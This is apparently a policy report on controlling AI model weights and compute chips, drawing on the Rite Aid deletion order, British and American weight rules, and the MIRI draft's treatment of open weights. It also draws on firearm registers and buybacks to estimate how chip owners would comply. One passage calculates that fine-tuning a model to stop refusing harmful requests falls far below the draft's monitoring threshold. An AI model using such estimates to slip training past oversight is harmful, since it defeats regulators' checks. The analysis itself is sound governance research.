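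The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops, also involved copies held by other companies. Under the order, which a federal court entered in February 2024, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos. It had 60 days to identify third parties that had received them and tell them to do the same, according to The HIPAA Journal. The instruction also had to cover algorithms developed from the images, according to the FTC's announcement. A regulator can easily check that Rite Aid sent the instructions, but not that every recipient obeyed. Locke Lord (2024) lists similar orders against Ring, which makes home security cameras, and Edmodo, an education platform.

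An order to delete a frontier model would face much stronger resistance. Its weights could be worth billions of dollars, and 90 days would be plenty of time to hide a copy. The FTC was also acting against companies it had accused of breaking the law. A developer that had trained its model lawfully would have a better claim to compensation, much like the owner of confiscated chips.

The phrase "in whole or in part" would cause problems with open models. People routinely train published models further, or use one model's output to train another. An order that covered everything derived from a popular open model could apply to thousands of models, including some whose owners did not know they were derived from it. A narrower order might cover only the original file, but holders could evade that order by altering the file slightly.

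### Britain's ban on possessing certain models

The United Kingdom has gone further than the FTC by criminalising possession. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The Act defines a tool to include programs, electronic information and services, so the offence appears to cover a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

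The ban would not seem to cover a general image model merely because someone could misuse it. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had made or adapted it for the prohibited purpose, for example by training it further on illegal images. This requirement protects ordinary users of open models, but it would not suit a model that was dangerous because of its general abilities. A law against possessing such a model would have to name it or define a prohibited level of capability, which an ordinary holder might have no way to measure.

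The Act has a defence for people who received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another protects people who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what they had. Others cover people investigating crime, the intelligence services, and the communications regulator Ofcom in its online-safety work. A company that stores users' files does not commit the offence if it was unaware of the tool and removes it promptly on finding out. This gives hosts a reason to act on reports without requiring them to inspect every file in advance.

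The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and some provisions took effect two months later, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. In late August, the offence was still marked as not in force, so there are no prosecutions from which to judge the ban. A minister has to set the starting date by regulation.

Another British ban on files took effect on 6 November 2026, when possessing certain kinds of extreme pornography became a crime in England and Wales. The Indian Express's *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026) explains that possession is a continuing act, so people who already had such images needed to delete them before that date. The government published its guidance only three weeks earlier. Holders did not have to report the files or hand them over, so the police had no files to process, but there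 is also no record of how many people complied.

One detective said it would be hard to monitor compliance with Britain's ban on possessing some extreme pornography, and the head of her unit wanted officers to concentrate on distributors (UA.News, *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, summarising a report in The Guardian). A ban on open weights would probably work in much the same way, mainly through pressure on the sites that distribute them.

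### American controls on moving weights

The United States has tried to control the export of weights instead of their possession. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded, companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and did not limit how many copies a developer could keep in the United States.

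A rule of this kind suits a developer with secured weights, because the developer knows when it is sending them abroad and can apply for permission first. The rule would not stop a thief, though it would add a criminal charge if investigators caught him. The exemption for published weights was practical because foreigners could already download them, but it also let a developer avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model.

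A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Downloading the weights of a Chinese model might well count as an import, but it is less clear how the ban would affect someone who already had them. Other bills would keep the Chinese company DeepSeek's software off government devices. Those rules would be much easier to enforce because the government can inspect its own computers.

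### Why the MIRI draft leaves open models in use

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't attempt to collect or delete existing weights, including public ones. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open models, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could therefore keep using these models, even though the draft would prohibit training new ones with that much compute.

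Scher and colleagues chose this approach because controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training. Barnett also argues that people would accept restrictions more easily if they could keep the AI services they already relied on. Both arguments assume that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett still assumed this in August 2026, but warned that companies could soon build catastrophically dangerous models.

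The assumption is demanding, because Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model also includes one that people could modify to cause catastrophic harm. The draft tries to limit such modifications by banning post-training above 10²³ FLOP, about 2.5% of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. That should make it harder to turn an old model into a much more capable one.

It would not prevent smaller changes, such as training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 30 billion weights on ten million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish in about two minutes at half their peak speed. That is less than a five-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft starts to require approval, so no inspector would have to know about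 the training.

The draft's treatment of open weights thus assumes that nobody can make existing models catastrophically dangerous with a modest amount of extra training. If that is wrong, governments would have to monitor many of the small clusters the draft leaves alone.

### Whether to restrict release earlier

The main argument for controlling a model's release is that the model is hard to recall afterward. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government could lift a restriction that turned out to be unnecessary. He also stresses that researchers cannot reliably tell in advance which model will be catastrophically dangerous. He therefore wants developers to report their models' capabilities to governments, with protection for whistleblowers and perhaps outside audits or resident inspectors, so that officials learn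 of a dangerous model before its release.

Scher and colleagues would intervene even earlier, before anyone trains such a model. A ban on release still leaves the weights with a developer who might use them secretly or lose them to a thief. But a training ban also stops many useful models, and a government has less evidence of danger before a model exists than after testing it.

Supporters of open release have a serious case. A university laboratory that has the weights can study how a model works internally and check the developer's claims about it. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' data to another company, and a business can keep using it if the developer raises prices or withdraws the service. Supporters also argue that restricting release would give more power to the few companies that own most of the world's computing capacity, and to the officials who decide what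 those companies may publish.

Supporters also argue that regulators should judge a release by the harm it adds. If a Chinese developer has already published an equally capable model, an American ban would deprive Americans of a domestic alternative without keeping the capability from criminals. This argument is persuasive for models no better than those already available, but weaker for the first model with a particular dangerous ability, because publishing that model would make the ability available to everyone.

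Developers could reduce the conflict by offering a new model through their own servers first and publishing the weights months later. During that time, outside testers could look for dangerous uses, including by training the model further, and the developer could still withdraw it. The delay would burden researchers and small companies, but far less than a permanent ban would. The testers might still miss an ability that someone discovers a year after release, when the weights are already on thousands of drives.

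## Do holders declare what they have? Evidence from firearm registers

Supporters of a chip register expect most owners to declare their chips, while opponents expect anyone with much to lose to hide them. The closest evidence comes from laws that made people register guns they already owned.

### The holder's choice

An owner who considers only money would compare the value of declaring with the value of concealing. Declaring is worth R + B − K, where R is the value of using the chips openly, B is any payment from the government, and K is the cost of any liability the declaration exposes, such as a fine for having bought the chips illegally. Concealing is worth (1 − p)V − pF, where V is the value of using the chips in secret, p is the chance that the authority finds them, and F is the penalty. The second formula assumes that an owner who is caught gets nothing from the hidden chips.

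In an invented example, a company that hides its chips earns $2.0 million if it is not caught, but has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $1.0 million. Hiding the chips is therefore worth 0.7 × $2.0 million − 0.3 × $1.0 million, or $1.1 million. If the company declares them, it earns $0.8 million, because inspectors would forbid its most profitable work. Declaring would also expose it to $0.5 million of liability, which leaves $0.3 million, so the company hides its chips.

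If the government waived the liability, declaring would be worth $0.8 million to the company, which is still too little to persuade it to declare. An additional payment of $0.4 million would raise the value to $1.2 million, and the company would declare.

The government could instead make concealment less attractive. With the liability waived and no payment, the company would declare if the chance of detection rose above 40% or the penalty rose above $2.0 million. But raising the penalty works poorly when detection is very unlikely. At a 2% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $58 million, which a small company could not pay.

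Most lawful owners have an easier choice. The university laboratory from earlier sections has no illegal purchase to confess, and its three servers are worth the same to it hidden or declared. With V equal to R and no payment or liability, declaring is better by p(R + F), so the laboratory should declare if there is any chance of detection.

That advantage can be very small, though. If the servers are worth $750,000, the penalty is $100,000 and the chance of detection is 1%, declaring is better by only $8,500. A 2% chance that a later government would use the register to take the servers without paying for them would cost the laboratory $15,000 on average, enough to reverse the choice. Many American gun owners seem to have been in roughly this position.

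### Assault weapons in three American states

New York and Connecticut tightened their bans on assault weapons in early 2013, after the Newtown school shooting. "Assault weapon" is a legal category covering mostly semi-automatic rifles with features such as a pistol grip or a folding stock. Both states let people keep the guns they already had if they registered them.

New Yorkers had until 15 April 2014 to register their assault weapons, and registration was free. They could instead sell the gun to a dealer or out of state, or permanently remove the features that made it an assault weapon. Anyone who did none of these risked a misdemeanor or felony charge and possibly one to four years in prison, according to *New York gun owners defy SAFE Act* in America's 1st Freedom, a National Rifle Association magazine. The Trace's *Why the low turnout for New York's assault weapons registry isn't a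 surprise* (2015) reported that 23,847 owners registered 44,485 guns.

State officials ignored and then refused a radio host's request for those numbers, and released them only after he sued, according to Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016). A court found that the law kept individual forms secret, but not totals. GBH's *Flouting the law, some New Yorkers won't register guns* (2015) reports that one owner in Cohoes said he saw no need to register and that friends had told him not to bother.

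In Connecticut, owners of assault weapons had to apply for a certificate by 1 January 2014. According to NRA-ILA (2013), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, a first failure to register was a misdemeanor if the owner could prove he had the gun before the ban and had otherwise obeyed the law. State police received 50,242 applications, according to BuzzFeed's *There are more than 50,000 assault weapons in Connecticut*. Michael Lawlor, a state official, told Connecticut Public (2014) that the state did not know how many unregistered guns remained and would not go around searching for them.

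Illinois banned assault weapons in January 2023. Owners who wanted to keep theirs had to file a free online declaration between 1 October 2023 and 1 January 2024. The declaration also had to list certain attachments and .50-calibre ammunition. A first offence is a misdemeanor and later ones are felonies. By the deadline, 29,357 people had declared 68,992 guns, according to The Center Square's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*. The total number of people declaring nearly doubled in the final week.

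Anyone in Illinois who kept an unregistered rifle at home had very little chance of being caught. WBEZ's *Illinois assault weapon registrations by the numbers* (2024) reports that more than 80 county sheriffs announced they would not comply with or enforce the law. Even in Cook County, where the sheriff supported the law, his office said it could discover an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime. Adam Winkler, a law professor at UCLA, told WBEZ that the registration requirement was like asking people to register if they smoke marijuana.

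Money and risk do not explain all of the non-compliance. Many owners believed that the law violated their constitutional rights, and some refused in public. The Republican politician Darren Bailey filmed himself shooting at a target that read "I will NOT comply".

Other owners may have been confused. The state adopted its final rules only after the deadline. NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* (2024) reports comments from Robert Bevis, a gun dealer who was suing to overturn the ban. He said that some owners did not know the ban covered certain shotguns and pistols, and that the state could have written to every licence holder but did not. Bevis had an interest in blaming the state, but writing to every licence holder does seem an obvious step.

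Bevis also said he would not register after the deadline, because "you'd basically be saying you have an illegal weapon". State police kept the website open and said there was no separate penalty for late filing. But the Illinois State Police guidance *Protect Illinois Communities Act, Regulation on Assault Weapons* says a county could still treat a late declaration as invalid. Someone who had owned a gun lawfully for years therefore acquired a liability, K in the formula, the day after the deadline. About 6,200 more people registered in January anyway, which suggests that closing a register at the deadline would lose useful declarations.

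### Canada's register

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 covered ordinary rifles and shotguns as well as restricted weapons. Owners needed a licence and had to register every gun by the end of 2002. The programme had cost a net C$946 million by March 2005, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006).

The Canada Firearms Centre, which ran the programme, reported for 2003–04 that almost 90% of owners had complied with the licensing rules. The next year it published no estimate. William Baker, the former head of the centre, explained why to a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #5 for Public Safety and National Security*). The centre had calculated the rate by dividing the number of licence holders by 2.2 or 2.3 million, an estimate of the number of Canadian gun owners made in about 2000. Baker stopped this because the centre could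 not confirm the number of owners, and he doubted that anyone could.

A better test comes from about 1.2 million restricted and prohibited guns that were already in an older register. The new law required their owners to register them again. The government wrote to the owners, but more than three years after the deadline about half of the guns were still not in the new system. Officials had asked police in one part of British Columbia to look for the owners.

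Half is only a rough measure of compliance, because a 1994 study found that many entries in the old register were outdated or wrong. Some of the missing guns may have been destroyed or taken abroad, and some of the letters probably went to the wrong address. The true rate among guns still in Canada was probably higher than half, though nobody knows by how much. A list of chip buyers would become outdated in the same way if the authority did not learn when chips were resold, exported or scrapped.

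Canada also accepted incomplete descriptions of guns to encourage people to register. The Auditor General later looked at almost 142,000 registered guns that the centre had first checked when they changed hands. The centre had corrected the make in 12% of the records and the serial number in 3%. In the earlier example of a chip register, holders declared 9,300 chips. If 3% of the serial numbers were wrong, about 280 declared chips would not match the manufacturer's list, more than the 160 still unexplained at the end of that search. A chip register could avoid most such errors by having owners upload serial numbers from their servers instead of typing them.

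### New Zealand's register

New Zealand began registering all lawfully held guns on 24 June 2023. Licence holders must register everything they own the first time one of several listed events, called "activating circumstances", applies to them. Anyone who reaches 24 June 2028 without such an event has until 31 August 2028 to register, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *When to register your arms items*.

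By June 2026, 138,115 of New Zealand's 219,955 licence holders had registered 683,435 guns (New Zealand Police, *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms*, 2026). The total had risen to 703,894 by the end of July (Firearms Safety Authority, *Licensing and Registry Snapshot*, 2026).

The 63% of holders who had registered is not yet a compliance rate, because many of the others did not have to register yet. Registration looks fast enough to include everyone by mid-2028, which would take about 3,400 new holders a month. The register had 81,400 holders in May 2025, according to Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm*, so it gained about 4,100 a month over the following year or so. But the last holders may be the hardest to persuade.

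The penalties were also serious. Under the law in force until September 2026, anyone who failed to provide the required information without a reasonable excuse could be fined up to NZ$10,000, according to the NZ Herald. Anyone who did so intentionally could be fined NZ$20,000 or imprisoned for two years. The new Arms Act raises penalties for arms offences, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Parliament passes new firearms laws*.

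Police have used these powers at least once. In March 2025 New Zealand Police (2025) announced the prosecution of a man who had registered five of his guns in 2023 but not the others. He first said he had assumed the law would change, and later said he had forgotten.

Licensing may do more than fines to make owners register. New Zealand requires gun owners to be "fit and proper" to hold a licence, and part of that test is whether they meet their duties under the register. An owner who wants to keep hunting lawfully therefore has a reason to register even if he thinks the police will never search his house. Illinois licenses gun owners too, but enforcement there depended heavily on sheriffs, many of whom opposed the law.

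New Zealand's duty to register also covers every lawful gun, so it does not single out owners of a newly banned weapon. This probably makes people less suspicious, although New Zealand had banned and bought back many semi-automatic guns in 2019.

In September 2026 the New Zealand government moved the register from the police to an independent regulator, partly to win owners' trust. The minister responsible, Nicole McKee, said that people are more likely to comply when they trust the regulator (New Zealand Government, *New firearms system takes effect*, 2026). That is plausible, but the new regulator has not existed long enough to test it.

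### Why compliance rates mislead

A compliance rate is the number of items declared divided by the number the law covers. For most of these registers, the authorities knew the number declared but could only guess at the total, so the rates below depend heavily on that guess.

| Place | Declared | Total used for comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 44,485 guns | 1 million guns, from a trade association | 4.4% |
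| New York | 23,847 owners | 1 million owners, from the same association | 2.4% |
| Connecticut | 50,242 applications | 372,000 rifles, from the same association | 13.5% |
| Illinois | 29,357 people | 2.4 million licence holders | 1.2% |
| Illinois | 29,357 people | 480,000 owners, from a national poll | 6.1% |
| Illinois | 29,357 people | 79,000 owners, if 50,000 did not register | 37% |
| Canada | About 600,000 guns | 1.2 million guns in an older register | About 50% |
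| New Zealand | 138,115 people | 219,955 licence holders, before the final deadline | 63% |

The New York and Connecticut totals come from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association. The association has access to sales data, but it may have had reason to prefer a figure that made the laws look futile. Hudson Valley One reports its New York estimate as a million guns, while The Trace reports it as up to a million owners. Those who registered had almost two guns each, so a million owners might have had nearly two million guns.

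The association started from an estimate, based on national sales and manufacturing figures, that Connecticut had 1.2 million rifles, and judged that 372,000 of them used high-capacity magazines. In his Hartford Courant column *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, Haar treats the 372,000 as a rough guide to the number of assault weapons. He notes that the figure predates a period of record sales, so the real total was probably higher. It also leaves out the pistols and shotguns that the law covered. Haar's estimate that 100,000 people may have failed to register assumes that each owned three or four of the guns.

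The most quoted compliance rate for Illinois has the opposite problem, because it divides by an exact count of the wrong group, the 2.4 million people with the licence that every lawful gun owner there needs. Most of them probably had nothing to declare, so the rate makes compliance look worse than it was. In a 2022 poll, 20% of American gun owners said they owned an AR-15, the best-selling rifle of this type. If the same was true in Illinois, about 480,000 people there had one. A gun dealers' group put compliance at 4% to 8%, according to the Lincoln Daily News, which would mean that roughly 370,000 to 730,000 people had guns to declare.

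Gun sellers and others also suggested that "tens of thousands" of people had failed to register. If the number was 50,000, more than a third of owners complied. At the other extreme, one dealer was confident that Illinois had at least ten million of the banned guns. That would be about four for every licence holder, including those who own only a hunting shotgun. The poll is probably the best of these sources, but it was national and covered only one kind of rifle.

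Differences between places can be just as misleading. Fewer than 1% of licence holders in Cook County made declarations, a lower rate than in Illinois as a whole. The county had already banned many of the same guns in 2013, so its residents may have had fewer to declare rather than being less willing to comply.

A gun may also go unregistered because its owner sold it, moved it out of state or modified it so that the ban no longer applied. Until the end of 2013, people in Connecticut could pass a banned gun to a dealer for sale out of state without registering it, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *PA 13-220—SB 1094*. Illinois did not require a declaration for guns kept outside the state, and the head of its rifle association said many owners were moving theirs out. Suppose a state starts with 100 banned guns. Owners sell or move 30 of them, modify another ten so that the ban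 no longer applies, and register 40. The simple compliance rate is 40%, but owners have registered two-thirds of the 60 guns the law still covers.

New Zealand has an exact count of licence holders, which makes its rate for people much more reliable, but it has no count of the guns they own. The police projection of 1.1 million guns by 2028 assumes that people who have yet to register own about five each, as many as those who already have. They could own more or fewer. For example, they may own fewer if people who buy and sell guns often had to register sooner. The rate for people also doesn't show whether someone with six guns declared only five, and it excludes people who have guns but no licence.

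Even with a long-running register, a government may not know how many guns are in its territory. Hawaii recorded 947,044 gun registrations between 2000 and 2025, according to the Hawaiʻi Department of the Attorney General's *Department of the Attorney General Releases Annual Firearm Registration Statistics* (2026). Some guns were registered more than once because they changed owners, and an unknown number have left the state.

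A low registration rate matters more for some purposes than others. According to Connecticut Public, Connecticut's law did not aim for a complete register, and the state could still charge anyone it caught with an unregistered gun. But a government trying to rule out a secret training run would need a nearly complete register.

### How chip owners differ from gun owners

The gun results mostly cover private individuals. Illinois did not require gun dealers to declare their business stock, and New Zealand has put off registering businesses until 2029, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Pānui* (2026). The results are therefore weak evidence of how Amazon or Google would respond to a chip register.

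There are good reasons to expect large companies to comply. A gun owner can keep a secret alone, but a company with a hidden cluster needs technicians to run it, and any of them could report it. If ten employees know about the cluster and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the invented example, that would be just enough to make the company declare once the government had waived the company's liability. Employees' decisions are not fully independent, since they may share a loyalty to the company or a fear of losing their jobs. Another reason to expect compliance is that an executive who signs a false declaration risks prison for profits that mostly go to shareholders.

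Sales records would also help officials find undeclared chips. When police in Illinois check a gun licence, they see a "Y" or an "N" for whether the holder has filed a declaration, according to Illinois State Police's *PICA Affidavit Endorsement Added to FOID Status Response* (2023). Police learn little from an "N", because the holder may never have owned a banned gun. If a manufacturer's records show that a company bought 200 H100s and the company has declared none, officials can ask where the chips are. They could also write to every known buyer before the deadline, as Illinois could have done with its licence holders.

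Chips should also be easier to count than assault weapons, because a chip can be identified by its model number, while a rifle's legal status can depend on its stock or barrel, which the owner can change. Counting becomes difficult again if the law exempts small clusters. A manufacturer may know that 5,000 chips went to small resellers without knowing how many buyers ended up with more than 16. An authority that divided declared chips by all chips sold, including the exempt ones, would repeat Illinois's mistake.

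Large companies would also struggle to hide a site from the power company, and they depend on suppliers for new chips, repairs and software. If suppliers could sell only to companies that had registered their chips, most cloud companies would lose far more by hiding old chips than they could gain. They would depend on registration much as a New Zealand hunter depends on his licence, so the rule could work even if officials rarely searched a building.

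These pressures are much weaker on small owners. A start-up with 20 H100s uses little power, may have bought its chips second-hand, and may have only two employees who know where they are. Its odds of being discovered could be nearly as low as an Illinois gun owner's. But most small owners would have no constitutional objection to registering a computer, and many would want to stay on good terms with investors and universities. They would probably register at a higher rate than New York gun owners did, but that is an inference from their incentives that no chip register has yet tested.

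The high value of chips gives their owners a reason not to comply. Those 20 H100s would have cost about $620,000 in 2025, far more than most people have invested in guns. If other companies obeyed a limit on training, hidden chips could be worth even more. A penalty large enough to deter a hunter might be a minor business expense for someone with 500 chips.

Some owners can sell abroad instead of declaring what they have. Many American gun owners want to keep their guns, but a dealer in AI chips may only want to sell his, and smugglers already supply buyers in China. For the dealer, V is the price he can get abroad, and he has to avoid detection only until the shipment leaves. Anyone who has already broken export law has another reason not to declare, because a declaration could lead investigators to earlier sales.

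A register could therefore have high compliance and still miss a large number of chips. Suppose every country adopted a register, the five largest owners declared all their chips (71% of the world's AI computing capacity) and everyone else declared half. The register would cover about 85% of the total, a far higher share than any estimate for American assault weapons. It would still miss about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times Epoch AI's central estimate of the capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

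## Deadlines and payment: evidence from compulsory buybacks

New Zealand, Canada and Australia have all gone further than registration and paid owners to hand in guns they could no longer lawfully keep, though their deadlines and ways of setting prices differed. Their results are the closest available evidence of how owners might respond if a government ordered them to surrender AI chips for payment.

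### New Zealand's six-month deadline

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later the government reclassified many semi-automatic guns by order, and a law banning them took effect on 12 April. Owners had from 20 June to 20 December to hand them in.

According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), the consultancy KPMG set a base price for each make and model, using market values from just before the attack. Owners received 95% of the base price for a near-new gun, 70% for a used one that still worked well, and 25% for one in poor condition, including guns that did not fire. Someone with a rare gun could pay NZ$138 to have a panel value it.

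The police did not know exactly which guns people owned, so the price list grew from 314 models in June to 454 in October. They increased only 273 payments across more than 36,000 transactions after owners had handed in their guns, mostly because assessors had rechecked a gun's condition. But the Office of the Auditor-General found that changes during the buyback confused and frustrated some owners. Owners who see prices corrected upwards also have a reason to delay handing in their guns.

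Most people brought their guns to one of 605 public collection events, where a machine bent each gun in three places. A typical event needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. From mid-September, 43 gun shops also accepted guns and took in about 11% of the total. Owners could instead have a gunsmith permanently modify a gun to make it legal, with up to NZ$300 towards the cost, but the police did not offer this until three months into the scheme. Owners handed in more guns towards the end, as happened in an earlier Australian buyback.

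By February 2020 owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns. Police estimates of the number of banned guns ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the compliance rate could have been anywhere from 26% to nearly 100%. The Auditor-General declined to choose a figure. The Fraser Institute's *Trudeau government 'buy back' firearms plan may cost up to $6.7 billion* puts the rate between a quarter and a third, but that fits only the highest police estimates.

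The police had much better information about military-style semi-automatics, because their owners had needed a special licence endorsement. Of the 15,037 on record, owners had handed in 67%, and another 28% were in the process of being surrendered, valued or licensed for continued use. The police had telephoned the owners of the remaining 817, some of which may have been errors in the records. The high compliance rate suggests that records make a surrender order work better, though people who had gone through extra licensing may also have been more willing to obey.

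Payments to owners were on course to reach about NZ$120 million, less than the NZ$150 million budgeted. The police had estimated that administration would cost NZ$18 million, before they knew the cost of the computer system, but later expected it to cost up to NZ$35 million, or about NZ$570 a gun.

The government paid gun dealers only what their stock had cost, but close to the retail price for guns they owned personally. About 20% of dealers handed in guns as personal property at public events before the police stopped the practice. The police didn't accuse them of cheating but planned to review the payments. Chip resellers would face the same temptation if a government paid less for chips in a warehouse than for chips in use.

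### Canada's moving deadline

Canada banned more than 1,500 gun models on 1 May 2020, effective immediately. An amnesty protected existing owners from prosecution until 30 April 2022, according to NRA-ILA's *Canada's Gun Confiscation Scheme* (2021), but the government was not ready to buy the guns by then. It amended the amnesty four times between March 2022 and October 2025, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Order Declaring an Amnesty Period (2020)* (2020). The October 2023 amendment moved the deadline to 30 October 2025, according to RRI Canada's *More Time*, and the government later moved it to 30 October 2026. It also banned more models in December 2024 and March 2025.

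Canada paid businesses first. They gave up more than 12,000 guns between November 2024 and April 2025 for over C$22 million, or roughly C$1,800 per gun. A pilot scheme for individuals collected just 25 guns, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026), and several provinces resisted the programme.

Individuals across the country then had from 19 January to 31 March 2026 to declare their guns if they wanted to be paid. Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026) announced that the government would process declarations mainly first-come, first-served while funds lasted. This gave owners a reason to declare early, but they could not be sure of payment. Public Safety Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026) reports that more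 than 37,000 people declared over 67,000 guns.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. The government responded by extending the amnesty again, until 90 days after the ruling, but it did not reopen the offer of payment (Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026)). An owner who missed the March deadline can therefore keep his banned guns without risk of prosecution until some time in 2027, but he will not be paid if he has to give them up.

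Once the offer of payment had closed, these owners had little reason to act before the ruling, because those who waited may be able to keep their guns if the court strikes down the ban. *REMINDER* (Wilson, 2026), a notice from the gun owners' group leading the case, told them they could let the old deadline "come and go without worry". In late October the minister in charge confirmed that the buyback was nearing its end (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). The court heard the case on 9 and 10 November and has not yet ruled. If the government loses, it wants the court to suspend the ruling for 12 months so that it can pass a new law, according to Wilson in Rebel News' *'We'll hold the line'*.

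By June 2026, Canadian owners and businesses had declared, handed in or destroyed about 142,000 guns. That is more than the estimated 136,000 the government had set aside money for, but the budget was not presented as covering every banned gun. In 2021 the Parliamentary Budget Officer reported two estimates of the number of guns covered by the 2020 ban alone, 150,000 from the government and 518,000 from the gun industry. The response rate would be 95% on the first estimate and 27% on the second, but both rates are too high because the 142,000 includes guns that Canada banned later.

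A declared gun may also still be in its owner's house. Rebel News, a partisan outlet that opposes the ban, reported that federal data listed C$58.4 million in payments to individuals at the end of September but included no count of the guns collected from them (*Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*).

### Australia's buybacks

Australia ran its first national buyback after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in 1996. New Zealand's police drew heavily on that experience when they designed their own scheme, with help from two Australians. They adopted Australia's practice of pricing guns by make and type. They also learned from Australia to advertise widely, collect magazines as well as guns, and accept guns from unlicensed owners without prosecuting or paying them.

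The current buyback followed the attack at Bondi Beach, Sydney, on 14 December 2025, in which two gunmen killed 15 people. The federal government passed a law for a national buyback in January 2026, but the plan stalled over how to run it and who would pay, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack*. Only New South Wales, which includes Sydney, and the small Australian Capital Territory have joined the buyback.

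New South Wales limits the number of guns a person can own instead of banning particular models. Recreational hunters can keep four, while farmers and sport shooters can generally keep ten. The state began buying the surplus on 2 November 2026 and will continue for 12 months. The Grenfell Record's *Gun buyback program set for Grenfell in 2027* reports that owners must book an appointment at a police station and that stations are joining in stages.

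This resembles the MIRI draft, which would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A limit on the number of items lets owners keep their best ones and hand in the rest. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this by limiting computing power instead of the number of chips, so an owner who kept newer, faster chips could keep fewer of them.

The first phase pays a fixed price for each type of gun, for example A$1,000 for a revolver and A$450 for an air rifle, according to Infostart's *Gyökeresen átalakítják a fegyvertartást Ausztráliában az antiszemita lövöldözés nyomán* (2026). A second phase in early 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for guns worth more than A$3,000, so owners of expensive guns have good reason to wait. Someone with a rifle worth A$2,500 seems to get the worst deal, since it is worth too little for the second phase but far more than the first phase pays.

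In the first month, owners handed in 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together, that is about 4% of the 274,000 guns the state thinks it could receive. This is weak evidence about compliance, because only six police stations were taking guns in November. The state already has a register of more than a million guns, so it should eventually be able to identify owners who have kept too many.

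### What the buybacks can and cannot show

| | New Zealand | Canada | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the ban | Six days after the attack | Same day as the announcement | Limits passed before the buyback |
| Time to hand in or declare guns | Six months | Ten weeks for individuals to declare | 12 months |
| Extensions | None for most owners; extra time for dealers and pending applications | Repeated; now until 90 days after a court ruling | None so far |
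| Price | Percentage of the pre-attack price, by model and condition | Set amounts, while funds last | Fixed by type, with a later phase for expensive guns |
| Collection | Public events, gun shops, police stations | Appointments with police or mobile units | Appointments at police stations |
| Guns so far | 61,332 handed in or modified | About 142,000 declared, handed in or destroyed | 1,949 handed in |
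| Estimated total | 55,000 to 240,000 | 150,000 to 518,000 under the 2020 ban | Up to 274,000 |
| Cost | About NZ$155 million, including administration | C$248.6 million budgeted for payments | Hundreds of millions of Australian dollars |

New Zealand, with a firm deadline, finished much sooner than Canada, whose deadline shifted, but the table doesn't show that the deadline was the reason. New Zealand's Parliament passed its ban almost unanimously, while Canada's government imposed its ban without a vote in Parliament and then faced opposition from provinces and a long court case. Nobody ran the same buyback with two different deadlines, so the effect of the deadline itself can only be inferred by comparing countries.

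Evidence on prices is also thin. In a survey of 438 people at New Zealand's collection events, 78% thought their payment was fair, but the survey missed people who had stayed away because of the price. The condition of the guns is more informative. Assessors rated 58% as near-new and only 2% as poor, whereas the voluntary American buybacks discussed earlier tended to attract older guns in worse condition. Compulsion and paying by model and condition probably both contributed to this difference, but the figures don't show how much each mattered.

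Payment was not everyone's only motive. Owners handed in nearly 9% of New Zealand's guns under the amnesty, which paid nothing.

High compliance with a buyback does not establish that it reduces crime. The Auditor-General did not try to measure the effect on safety, and recommended that the police do so. New Zealand's public accident insurer, which helped pay for the buyback, forecast that it would save NZ$1.76 in injury claims for every dollar it contributed. In Australia, gun deaths were already declining before the first buyback, and researchers still disagree about how much it contributed to the later fall. Even clear evidence about gun buybacks would be of little use for chips, because the harm from a secret training run has almost nothing in common with the harm from a shooting.

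### What American law would require the government to pay

New Zealand, Canada and New South Wales decided for themselves how much to offer owners. In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This normally means the market value at the time of the taking. The cost of a chip law there would therefore depend on whether courts see it as taking the chips or only regulating them.

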